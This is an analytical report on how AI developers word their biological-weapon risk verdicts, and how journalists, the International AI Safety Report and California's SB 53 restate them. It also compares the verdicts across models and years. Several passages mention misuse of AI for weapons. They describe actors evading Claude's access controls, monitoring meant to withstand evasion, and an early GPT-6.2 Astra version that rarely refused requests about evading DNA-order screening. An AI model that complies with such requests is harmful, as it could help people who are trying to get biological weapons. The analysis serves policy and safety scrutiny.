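Companies have some influence over how journalists word a claim, but perhaps less than critics assume. The replication study that describes Adams and colleagues' result found that exaggerated causal claims in health news were strongly associated with exaggerated claims in the press releases behind them. It found no sign that exaggeration led to more coverage. The association could arise because journalists copy press releases, or because everyone tends to exaggerate certain findings.

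*Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial, tested the first explanation by suggesting changes to press releases so that their causal claims matched the evidence. When researchers had suggested changes to the press release's headline, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% when they had not. The main claims in the stories didn't change significantly. The comparison included press releases whose writers had rejected the suggestions, so it probably understates the effect of careful wording. According to the paper, sub-editors usually write the headlines, which puts headlines one step further from the press release than the story.

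In the AI cases, the companies bear much of the responsibility for some readings and almost none for others. Semafor's 2024 headline followed the tone of OpenAI's own summary. Perrigo's opening sentence about would-be terrorists fairly reflects what Kaplan told him. Kaplan said that in uplift trials Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search and earlier models. He named Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, as an example of the person he feared. Anthropic's threshold is about people with a basic technical background, but a reader who pictures McVeigh will think of a determined killer, not a science graduate.

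OpenAI gave Fortune grounds for both of the contradictory claims in its story. Boaz Barak, a member of the company's technical staff, posted that "the risk is very real" and that the company "can't say for sure" that ChatGPT agent could enable a novice to cause severe harm. These statements are compatible because a risk can be real without being proven, but the first makes a better headline. OpenAI also used the same label, High, for models that have the capability and models that might. It could have made the doubt harder to overlook by giving precautionary cases their own label.

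The word "novice" was OpenAI's choice too. Most people take it to mean a complete beginner. OpenAI defines it more narrowly in its framework, but few readers of a news story will look there. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for "highest risk tier", or for Semafor's and IBTimes UK's changes, because it stated its lack of evidence in the same sentence as the threat.

Anthropic sent mixed signals in September 2026. Its misuse report opens by describing operations in which "threat actors tried to use Claude for malicious activity", and lists biology among the areas covered. The disclaimer about intent comes much later in the report, which Fox Business said was 154 pages long. Anthropic also compared the cases with the Soviet biological weapons programme, in which thousands of scientists didn't know the real purpose of their work. It claimed to be the first company to publish evidence of potential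 misuse for biological weapons. The Washington Examiner restated this claim as the "first known admission", dropping the word "potential". Volz quoted a former Pentagon official, who had reviewed the report before publication, calling the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers".

Anthropic's reasoning makes the suspicion hard to dispel. The company argues that sophisticated actors use the legitimate side of biology for "plausible deniability", so innocent-looking research doesn't count for much in a scientist's favour. It points instead to military links and attempts to evade its controls. Those are reasonable grounds for concern, but a scientist in a country Anthropic doesn't serve would have to evade the controls to use Claude for any purpose. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic cited its regional restrictions as the basis for the bans, not its prohibition on weapons work.

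Journalists couldn't test Anthropic's claims because the company had withheld the necessary details. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the media "uncritically regurgitates" company claims nobody can verify. The user was right about verification, but the complaint is less fair to stories such as Fox Business's, which attributed the claims to Anthropic and repeated its doubts. Reporters who can't check a company's evidence can still report how much the company claims to know. The Washington Examiner wrote that scientists had used Claude to develop weapons, even though Anthropic's sentence on intent was available to it.

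## How policymakers and their advisers used the verdicts

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on AI for governments. World leaders called for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on it. The report makes no policy recommendations, but officials who never read system cards may well read it. Its writers also have far more space than a journalist to reproduce a developer's hedges in full.

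### The first edition, January 2025

The first edition of *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) came out four months before Anthropic's precautionary verdict on Claude Opus 4. It stated that a range of models had provided "no significant improvement" over weapon plans made with only the internet. The sentence doesn't show whether "significant" has its statistical meaning, so an official could easily take it as proof that the models gave little help. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is clearer. It reported that earlier trials had found no effects or small ones, "generally statistically insignificant", and warned that the samples were small.

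Bengio also reported that OpenAI had raised its rating of biological risk from "low" to "medium" because its o1 models could meaningfully assist experts. Bengio added that OpenAI "did not assess the models' usefulness for novices". That remark is fair, since OpenAI had relied on multiple-choice tests, but it leaves out the company's disputed verdict that o1-preview did not give novices meaningfully improved assistance.

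The same edition contains an early use of "rule out", where Bengio wrote that recent test results made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". This wording combines a forecast with a presumption of danger. In a more even-handed late note on OpenAI's o3, then unreleased, he wrote that there was no information "to confirm nor rule out" major new risks. Anthropic's "cannot rule out" and OpenAI's "no definitive evidence" each express only half of that statement.

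Bengio also discussed the burden of proof as a matter of policy. Some early warning schemes require protections once new evidence of risk appears, while others make the developer provide evidence of safety before release. Waiting for evidence of danger could leave society unprepared, and acting without it could lead to ineffective or unnecessary measures.

### Did "could not rule out" turn into "can"?

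By October 2025, developers had issued several precautionary verdicts, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) mostly restated them carefully in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update between the two full editions. They reported that Anthropic had been unable to determine that Opus 4 had crossed the relevant thresholds, but couldn't rule out that further testing would show that it had. They wrote that OpenAI had been "unable to rule out" that ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 could assist novices, "despite lacking definitive evidence". OpenAI's own sentence was only about the missing evidence, and Bengio and colleagues took "unable to rule out" from Anthropic's verdict. The phrase is a reasonable description of OpenAI's position, but using it for both companies makes their wording seem more alike than it was.

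The key points in the same update are worded much less carefully. One begins, "AI capabilities are uplifting both biological and cyber threats". But in the section on biological risk, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "could soon assist" people in developing biological weapons, that the evidence was "limited and contested", and that experts still disagreed about whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers. An official who saw only the key points would have read that the threat had already grown.

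The update's section on cyberattacks also contains a better-specified hedge. Bengio and colleagues cited a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" make attacks more effective by 2027, and they printed "95-100% confidence" beside the phrase. They could not print such a figure for biology because none of the developers had given one.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues explained at least five times why developers had added safeguards in 2025, each time citing a possibility that the developers could not rule out.

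| Part of the 2026 edition | What the developers could not rule out |
|---|---|
| Key developments | that models "could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons" |
| Executive summary | that models "could assist novices in developing such weapons" |
| Introduction | that models "could assist novices with weapon development" |
| Biology chapter, key information | that models "could meaningfully assist novices in creating biological weapons" |
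| Biology chapter, main text | that systems "could assist novices in weapons development" |

All five are still statements about evidence, so they keep that part of the hedge, but three omit "meaningfully". A textbook can assist a novice a little, and so can almost any capable model, so a developer could hardly ever rule out assistance of any size. Without "meaningfully", the sentence sounds more alarming but is less informative, because it would have been true of many models that the companies released without extra safeguards.

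Bengio and colleagues were more exact in a box that covers each developer separately. They wrote that OpenAI "treats" its two models as High, and they quoted both its "precautionary approach" and its lack of "definitive evidence". They also noted that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered an early warning, but did not say it had reached the critical level. Their account of Anthropic differs slightly from the company's own wording. Anthropic wrote, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the company couldn't rule out what further testing would find, which suggests more strongly that more tests would settle the matter.

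Bengio and colleagues made a stronger claim about capability in the biology chapter, writing that a "real-world uplift study" had found that models without safeguards "provided substantial assistance" with tasks standing in for acquiring a biological weapon. They cited Anthropic's document on Opus 4, but the trial it describes tested only written plans, and Anthropic hadn't treated the result as proof of danger.

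Bengio and colleagues discounted earlier trials partly because their samples were small, yet Anthropic's groups were even smaller than those in OpenAI's 2024 study. They did add later in the chapter that larger studies were needed. Their cutoff for evidence was before December 2025, too early to include the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

Other organisations then summarised the summary. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, kept both "could not rule out" and "meaningfully", as did BISI's policy briefing, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* left out the doubt. It said that AI systems can provide technical information that "could potentially lower barriers for misuse", and that developers added safeguards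 "in response". Much of the press coverage made the same omission, which presents a precaution as a reaction to a known ability.

### "On the cusp" in a report to California's governor

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, and then convened a group of experts to advise on a new approach. The group published its findings in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). According to the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the report argued that evidence of AI models contributing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks had grown even since its March 2025 draft. In support, it quoted OpenAI's statement in an April system card that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

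The quotation is accurate but is weak support for that argument. OpenAI had first made this forecast in February, before the draft, so repeating it in April added no evidence. The new evidence in the April card was o3's higher score at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The phrase "on the cusp" is also better support for the claim that danger was approaching than for the claim that models were already contributing to it.

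*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations. OpenAI's forecast was thus part of the official case for a law that OpenAI would have to obey. The forecast may have had little influence on the outcome, because the law mainly requires companies to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, and a legislator could support that whether or not any model was close to a threshold.

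### Three advisory readings of the same caution

When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, many journalists had trouble with the missing evidence, but some biosecurity advisers approved of OpenAI acting without it. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, Teran praised OpenAI for choosing High "even without definitive evidence of risk". Teran wrote that OpenAI chose the classification because it believed there was a risk that the model could meaningfully help novices. This is closer to OpenAI's meaning than Fortune's statement that the model could provide such help.

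Teran then judged the decision by its safeguards. OpenAI had found that someone making a weapon would probably need to consult the model over weeks or months, so it designed its monitoring to look for prolonged patterns of use as well as single dangerous questions. Teran wanted to know how well the monitoring would withstand attempts to evade it, how OpenAI would vet researchers who asked for wider access, and how quickly it could step in. These are sensible questions about a precautionary verdict because outsiders can learn the answers even if nobody establishes what the model can do.

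The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, gives thresholds a more modest role. In its brief on biological thresholds, it reports that its members agree on one core test: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. It wants companies to use that threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards. On this reading, crossing the threshold doesn't amount to a finding that an attack has become likely.

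The Forum acknowledges that every company qualifies uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that the ambiguity leaves each developer to judge how much help is acceptable. It suggests that the industry agree on a meaning for "significant", but its own explanation of the consensus adds to the ambiguity. It writes that a model crosses the threshold if it "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled attackers need. A model that only saved time for people who would have succeeded anyway could meet that description, although it would not meet OpenAI's test, which requires that a model enable novices to do something they otherwise couldn't.

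A year later, *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the nonprofit SecureBio, warned governments not to rely on companies to raise the alarm. It begins with cybersecurity, where Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access to Claude Mythos so they could repair weaknesses before a wider release. SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. When Anthropic released Fable to the public two months later, officials worried that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide until the department lifted the restrictions.

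SecureBio thinks dangerous biological capability will probably emerge along a spectrum of uplift, with no "single, clear line", because a biological attacker still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, whereas software can attack other software directly. If that is right, a verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" gives governments poor warning, because the danger may grow considerably without any change in the verdict. SecureBio also points out that policymakers haven't decided who has the authority to declare that a threshold has been crossed, or what should happen next.

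Teran and SecureBio each describe a company taking precautions that no law required. Teran hopes other companies will do the same, while SecureBio doubts that governments can rely on voluntary precautions. SecureBio has the better argument on public policy, because OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High and o3 as below High on similar test results. An official who had planned around the label would have inferred a jump in danger that the tests didn't show.

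SecureBio proposes giving independent evaluators access to models, standardising their tests, and keeping advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. It would also make independent testing a condition of federal purchases and offer legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found. SecureBio tests models itself, so it would stand to gain from such rules. Even with standardised tests, a verdict would still require judgment. One commenter asked how a higher score on SecureBio's index of computer-based tests could show that a non-expert is more dangerous in a real laboratory. The developers' own tests leave the same question unanswered.

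### The words in the statutes

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The statutory text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines the law's central term, "catastrophic risk", as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model "will materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. One way a model can contribute is by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

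The definition answers the same five questions as a verdict, but differently.

| Question | OpenAI's High threshold | SB 53's catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who is helped? | People with a basic relevant technical background | Anyone |
| To do what? | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
| Compared with what? | The tools of 2021 | For information, public sources other than AI models of this kind |
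| By how much? | "Meaningful" help that enables them | "Expert-level" help that materially contributes to the stated harm |
| With what certainty? | Left to the verdict | "Foreseeable and material risk" |

California's definition of catastrophic risk quantifies the harm but uses only adjectives to describe how much the model must help. Its figure for harm is also far below the scale that developers have in mind for their upper thresholds. A model well below Anthropic's CB-2 threshold could still pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition if it gave expert-level help with a known agent that injured 51 people.

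The law's baseline is stricter than the ones some companies use. A developer can disregard information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, but only from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't disregard an answer just because a competitor's chatbot already gives it.

The phrase "materially contribute", like the developers' thresholds, leaves open whether uplift should be measured in relative or absolute terms. In the invented attack described earlier, help with the easy stage raised a novice's chance of success from 0.5% to 0.9%. Of every nine successes by novices with that help, five would have happened without the model, so the probability that a given success depended on it is 4/9, or 44%. In general, this probability is 1 − 1/R, where R is the relative uplift, provided the model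 never ruins an attempt that would have worked. It reaches 50% at 2× and 80% at 5×.

After an attack, relative uplift largely determines how plausibly the model can be blamed, even if the attacker's chances were always tiny. A court might also accept a material contribution on a probability below 50%. Before an attack, when a developer must decide whether a risk is "material", the absolute chance of success and the number of people likely to try matter more. A developer's verdict of "no meaningful uplift" doesn't settle whether the model is to blame or whether the risk is material.

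New York's RAISE Act uses the same harm figures, according to Anterola and colleagues. They write that both laws require companies to mitigate such risks, but this overstates what SB 53 requires. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. ARI's advocacy critique, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), objects that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

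That objection needs qualifying, because large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company promises safeguards at a threshold, it has a legal reason to deliver them once it declares that a model has crossed the threshold, but not if it declares the model below it. Whether a duty exists can therefore depend on the company's choice about the burden of proof. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

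The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk", for risks of "large-scale harm" from general-purpose models, as Bengio and colleagues note. The phrase does not specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount, so it leaves more to interpretation than California's definition does.

### Does a ban on misleading statements reward hedging?

SB 53 also forbids developers of the largest models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers can meet the law's reporting duties through a system card, so the ban covers the sentences examined here. The enacted version exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). Legislators had added that exemption to meet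 objections to the bill.

The ban appears to favour vague wording. "The model does not cross the threshold" could turn out to be false, whereas "we cannot rule out that it does" is almost impossible to refute, so a lawyer would probably prefer the second.

A statement can be true and still mislead. "Cannot rule out dangerous uplift" would be accurate even after a trial had clearly shown such uplift, but it would hide the main finding. "No significant increase", from a trial too small to detect a doubling, could falsely reassure readers. On a plain reading, the ban covers both statements, but nobody could enforce it without seeing the underlying results.

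The good-faith exemption gives some protection to companies that state their confidence precisely. If a company writes that it is 70–85% confident that a model is below a threshold, and the model later proves to be above it, the statement wasn't false, because the company had allowed for that outcome. Publishing its reasons would help to show that the statement was reasonable. A company that gives a number therefore takes less legal risk than one that writes "we have determined" on the same evidence. However, the exemption protects vague statements equally well, so it gives companies no reason to prefer a number to vague wording.

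A commenter on *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* argued that the law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject, in interviews for example. SB 53 still requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but they could volunteer less. Jared Kaplan's remarks to TIME about Opus 4 went further than Anthropic's written verdict and told the public more about what worried the company. A cautious legal department might now advise a chief scientist to keep to the system card.

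These incentives are probably weak in either direction. Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the law's $500 million threshold for large developers. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and ARI complains that the law has no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

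Employees who saw the test results are best placed to show that a verdict was misleading. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing serious safety risks if they report a violation of its disclosure rules to California's attorney general. Legislators removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed, so it may not cover some of the outside specialists whose judgment the biological verdicts increasingly depend on.

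## Whether the verdicts can be compared across years and companies

The verdicts are an uncertain guide to when dangerous biological capability arrived, because the companies' standards changed over the same years. In order, the verdicts seem to show the danger growing steadily: GPT-4 was not enough to make a weapon in 2023, deep research was "on the cusp" of helping novices in February 2025, and GPT-6.2 met OpenAI's High threshold in November 2026. During that time, the companies rewrote their thresholds, and some stopped presuming that a model was safe until tests showed otherwise. Either change could alter a verdict even if the models had stayed the same.

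Two of the thirteen verdicts coded in the table predate any safety framework at the company that issued them. In its GPT-4 system card of March 2023, OpenAI wrote that access to the model alone was not enough to develop an unconventional weapon, but that it could change what information people had compared with ordinary search tools. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that pairs of people planning a chemical or biological attack got no significant uplift from its model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the High rating in the latest row, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorts its biology tests under High and Critical.

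In the burden column, "danger" means that the developer presumed the model was below the threshold until evidence showed danger, and "safety" means the reverse.

| Verdict | Who is helped | To do what | Compared with what | By how much | With what certainty | Evidence must show | Framework | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | People seeking weapons | Develop weapons | Search tools | No amount given | Hedged | Not stated | None | Released, trained to refuse |
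| Llama 3.1 (Meta), Jul 2024 | People with low or moderate skill | Plan an attack | Internet | "Significant" | Flat denial | Danger | None | Open release |
| o1-preview, Sep 2024 | Novices | Create known threats | Existing resources | "Meaningfully improved" | Flat denial | Danger | OpenAI, 2023 | Released as Medium |
| Deep research, Feb 2025 | Novices | Create known threats | Existing resources | "Meaningfully" | Below, "on the cusp" | Danger | OpenAI, 2023 | Released as Medium |
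| o3, Apr 2025 | Novices | Create known threats | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" | Below, "on the cusp" | Danger | OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Released below High |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | People with basic training | Make and deploy weapons | Online resources of 2023 | "Significantly" | Cannot rule out | Safety | Anthropic, 2025 | ASL-3 protections |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | Novices | Create known threats | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" | No definitive evidence | Safety | OpenAI, Apr 2025 | High safeguards |
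| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind), Nov 2025 | People with low to medium resources | Carry out CBRN attacks | No generative AI | Enough for severe added harm | Flat denial | Unclear | Google DeepMind, Sep 2025 | Released |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Apr 2026 | Expert-backed teams | Make weapons far worse than COVID-19 | None in the threshold's text | "Significantly" | Not crossed, on a loose reading | Unclear | Anthropic, Apr 2026 | Lower threshold's protections |
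| Claude Mythos 5, Jun 2026 | Well-funded expert teams | Make novel weapons | AI of 2023 | Replaces scarce specialists | Not crossed, "much less clear" | Danger, in practice | Anthropic, May 2026 | Vetted users; filtered public version |
| GPT-5.6, Jul 2026 | Novices | Create known threats | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" | "Precautionarily" High | Safety | OpenAI, Apr 2025 | High safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, Jul 2026 | Well-funded expert teams | Make novel weapons | AI of 2023 | Replaces scarce specialists | "Determined" not to cross | Danger, in practice | Anthropic, May 2026 | Same protections as Opus 4.8 |
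| GPT-6.2, Nov 2026 | Novices | Create known threats | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" | "Meet" in the summary | Unclear | OpenAI, apparently Apr 2025 | Released with biology safeguards |

The thirteen verdicts form 78 possible pairs, but only three pairs, each within a single company, share a threshold, a framework version and a burden of proof. These are the verdicts on o1-preview and deep research, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, and Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

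### Do the verdicts show rising capability?

The best support for comparing verdicts across years comes from o1-preview and deep research. In September 2024 OpenAI flatly denied that o1-preview gave novices meaningfully improved assistance, and in February 2025 it said its models were close to doing so. Neither the definition nor the burden of proof had changed, so OpenAI probably thought its models had improved. It had some reason to think so, since it also reported in February that an unreleased version of deep research, without safety training, scored above 20% at every stage of a written test on making biological threats, a meaningful improvement over earlier models.

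Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 also support the claim, though less directly. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that its upper threshold, taken "at face value", already described Opus 4.7 and many other models. Anthropic called that reading very literal and decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. In May it rewrote the threshold to require that a model substitute for scarce specialists, which is a stricter test. A month later it was nevertheless much less sure that Mythos 5 fell short than it had been about Opus 4.7. Even if Anthropic had meant the stricter test all along, the threshold had not become easier to meet, so the natural explanation is that Mythos 5 was more capable.

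Comparing other pairs of verdicts this way would be misleading. In 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold concerning novices and known weapons. In 2026, it concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed one concerning experts and novel weapons. Because the thresholds differ, the two verdicts don't show a decline. The verdicts on Llama 3.1 and Opus 4 don't show how much models improved between 2024 and 2025 either, because Meta needed evidence that its model was dangerous, while Anthropic needed evidence that its model was safe. GPT-4 can't be compared this way because it had no threshold.

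Test scores are a more direct measure of capability, but they have the same problem. OpenAI reported a best score of 62% for deep research on virology troubleshooting and, seventeen months later, 55.5% for GPT-5.6. The score fell because the test became harder. In 2025, deep research had to pick one answer to each question, whereas in 2026, GPT-5.6 had to pick every true statement from a list of four to ten and no false ones. The human average also fell, from 40% on the easier version to 22.1% on the harder one.

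A chart of tacit knowledge scores in the GPT-5.6 card could mislead in the other direction. It shows an older model, GPT-5.4, at about 65% and the best GPT-5.6 model at 84.1%, but only the GPT-5.6 score counts refusals as correct. GPT-5.4 scored 83.8% when its refusals were counted the same way, so almost all of the apparent gain comes from the scoring.

Scores rose where the test format stayed the same. On the harder version of the virology test, Anterola and colleagues list about 30% for GPT-4o, 41% for GPT-5 and 52% for GPT-5.5. Models have therefore become better at these questions, but the test scores are much stronger evidence of this than the verdicts are.

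### Do they show only a changed standard of proof?

OpenAI's treatment of o3 and GPT-5 is the strongest evidence for this more sceptical claim. OpenAI assessed both models under the same framework and got similar test results, but it labelled o3 below High and GPT-5 High because it had changed how it handled doubt.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 form the opposite case, in which the models changed and the verdict didn't. On SecureBio's four tests, GPT-5.6's best versions beat GPT-5 by wide margins:

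| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 53.5% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 47.6% | 68.3% |

As a precaution, OpenAI treated both as High. High covers everything from "might help a novice" to just short of Critical, so a model can improve a great deal and still be rated High.

Readers can't tell from the labels alone whether a developer's risk estimate or its standard of proof has changed. Suppose a developer applies a label when the probability that a model is above the threshold exceeds some cutoff. A developer that needs proof of danger before applying the label might set the cutoff at 90%, and one that needs proof of safety before withholding it might set the cutoff at 10%. If the probability rises from 30% to 35% while the cutoff falls from 90% to 10%, the label changes although the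 model has hardly improved. If the probability then rises to 80%, the label stays the same, although the model is now much more likely to be above the threshold.

Changes in the burden of proof cannot explain every difference between verdicts. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day under the same policy but gave only Opus 4 the stronger protections, so that difference must reflect what Anthropic believed about the two models.

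### Do they keep each company's models in order?

Even if verdicts measure capability poorly, they might still rank one company's models correctly. OpenAI has six rows with a risk level, three below High (o1-preview, deep research and o3) and three at High (GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2). The labels rank nine of the fifteen possible pairs of models and leave six tied.

Eight of the nine rankings are probably right. The ranking of o3 and GPT-5 is doubtful because o3 scored higher on three of SecureBio's four tests. It is also the only ranking that compares neighbouring models, where readers would most need help. The lack of any downgrade is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI has said it would need evidence from laboratory studies to change a precautionary High verdict.

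Models with the same rating can still differ in ability. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, and OpenAI wrote that this was the first time smaller, faster members of a family had received a High rating. It acknowledged that the three differ in ability and adapted the safeguards to each. The flagship, Sol, scored highest of the three on three of the four tests for High, but the cheaper Terra scored highest on tacit knowledge. On two of the tests, GPT-5.6's best score was below that of the older GPT-5.5, which OpenAI attributed to saturated tests and noise.

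Models that share the label "High" don't necessarily have equal safeguards, and the label doesn't show how their biology scores or refusals differ. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores, but a more important change in its refusals. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders, unlike early versions of previous models such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the test.

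Anthropic's verdicts on Mythos 5 and Opus 5 agree with the company's own ranking, since it was more confident that Opus 5, the weaker model, fell short. But Opus 5 came out later, so a historian who assumed that newer models are stronger would conclude that Anthropic had become more relaxed about rising capability. Opus 4.7 can't be included in the ranking because Anthropic judged it against different wording.

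### The same verdict on different tests

OpenAI's conclusion that its models are below Critical in biology looks stable across 2026, but the evidence behind it changed with nearly every system card. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran three tests of biological design, and no result reached the level for concern. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two of those tests and added three that it considered more relevant to real threats. Again, no result reached the level for concern.

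GPT-5.6 had been furthest from that level on the two retired tests. It scored 7.6% on predicting protein binding, against a level of 30%, and 13.7% on designing DNA sequences, against 90%. In the only test that appears in both sets, the model predicts which modified virus shells will assemble. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528 on it, GPT-5.6 scored 0.529 and Astra scored 0.528, all below the level of 0.600. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes further exploratory tests that the November card added, including predicting which hypotheses unpublished experiments would support and running a simulated laboratory workflow.

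Replacing weak tests is better than keeping them for the sake of a consistent record, but "still not Critical" then means that each model fell below the levels set for its own tests. To compare two models, a developer has to run the new tests on the old model as well. OpenAI partly did this, reporting scores for GPT-5.6 on at least two of the new tests. On one of them, predicting how mutations change a protein's function, GPT-5.6 scored 0.30 and Astra scored 0.40.

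### A table from the wrong framework

Historians also need to check which edition of a system card they are reading. OpenAI published the deep research card as a PDF in February 2025 and hosts a web edition with the same date. The biological verdict, including the phrase "on the cusp", is identical in both, but a table near the beginning differs.

In the PDF, the table lists six product risks, such as malicious instructions hidden in web pages, with the measures OpenAI took against each. The web edition has a table of capability thresholds in the same place. It covers novices getting help to create known threats, experts developing novel ones, and a halt to development until "Critical-standard safeguards" exist. The web table closely resembles the framework OpenAI adopted two months after the card's date.

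The web table conflicts with the card itself, which rates deep research in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The table has only three, with no persuasion and with "AI Self-improvement" in place of autonomy. The sentence introducing the table still describes a list of risks and mitigations, so the mismatch is most likely an error in preparing the web page, not an attempt to rewrite the record.

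A careless reader of the web edition could conclude that OpenAI had judged deep research against the 2025 definitions, and that the verdicts on deep research and GPT-5 are therefore directly comparable. The web edition has no change log, unlike the GPT-6 Astra card, which lists its revisions by date. OpenAI also warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions and differ from those published at launch. The safest sources for a verdict's original meaning are the PDF from the time and the framework then in force.

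### Translating thresholds into a common unit

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is the most direct attempt to make the companies' thresholds comparable. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum, or "floor", that outsiders can audit, while leaving each company free to be stricter. They translate a threshold in several steps:

1. Turn the wording into a scenario with an attacker, a target and a method. The three companies' lower thresholds become a novice with basic science training using a known agent and a published protocol.
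2. Divide the attack into stages, and estimate the chance of passing each one without AI.
3. Find a test whose score can stand in for the model's ability at those stages.
4. Estimate the chances again with AI, and combine them into one figure with its uncertainty.

In cybersecurity, they could apply a shared floor, which they set at one complete run of a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs and Claude Mythos Preview completed six. OpenAI rated its model High and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold, so its model triggered nothing, although it was the more capable of the two. Under the shared floor, both models would have triggered stronger safeguards.

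For biology, the method failed at almost every step after the first. Anterola and colleagues call the companies' agreement at the lower threshold "only textual" because the companies use similar vague phrases without a shared measurement. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its version of that threshold.

There is too little evidence to express the risk as a number. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can check an estimated success rate against real cases, as analysts can with computer break-ins. No available test combines room for higher scores, acceptance across companies and coverage of a whole attack. The virology test has the first two but covers only one stage. Anthropic's trials with human participants cover more of an attack, but outsiders can't repeat them.

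The structure of an attack adds another difficulty, because an attacker has to pass every stage but may have several ways to pass one of them. In an invented example, an attacker has three independent ways to obtain a material, each with a 10% chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A model that treated this stage as a single 10% step would understate the risk by almost a factor of three. Experts disagree about which stages offer such alternatives.

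Anterola and colleagues describe what a floor would look like but don't set one. It would apply when the relative uplift in simulations exceeded a preset limit, such as 2×, "at the 90th percentile". The uplift would have to come from the hard stages, such as obtaining, preparing and releasing the agent, because models already do well on planning.

A standard meant to end ambiguity would need to state whether a 10% chance that the model more than doubles an attacker's success is enough to trigger the floor, or whether 90% of the simulations must exceed that limit. The first is the natural reading and puts the burden on showing safety, while the second would put it on showing danger. The 2× example also needs more justification, because Anthropic used that figure for scores on protocols written by PhD-level experts, not for a novice's chance of success.

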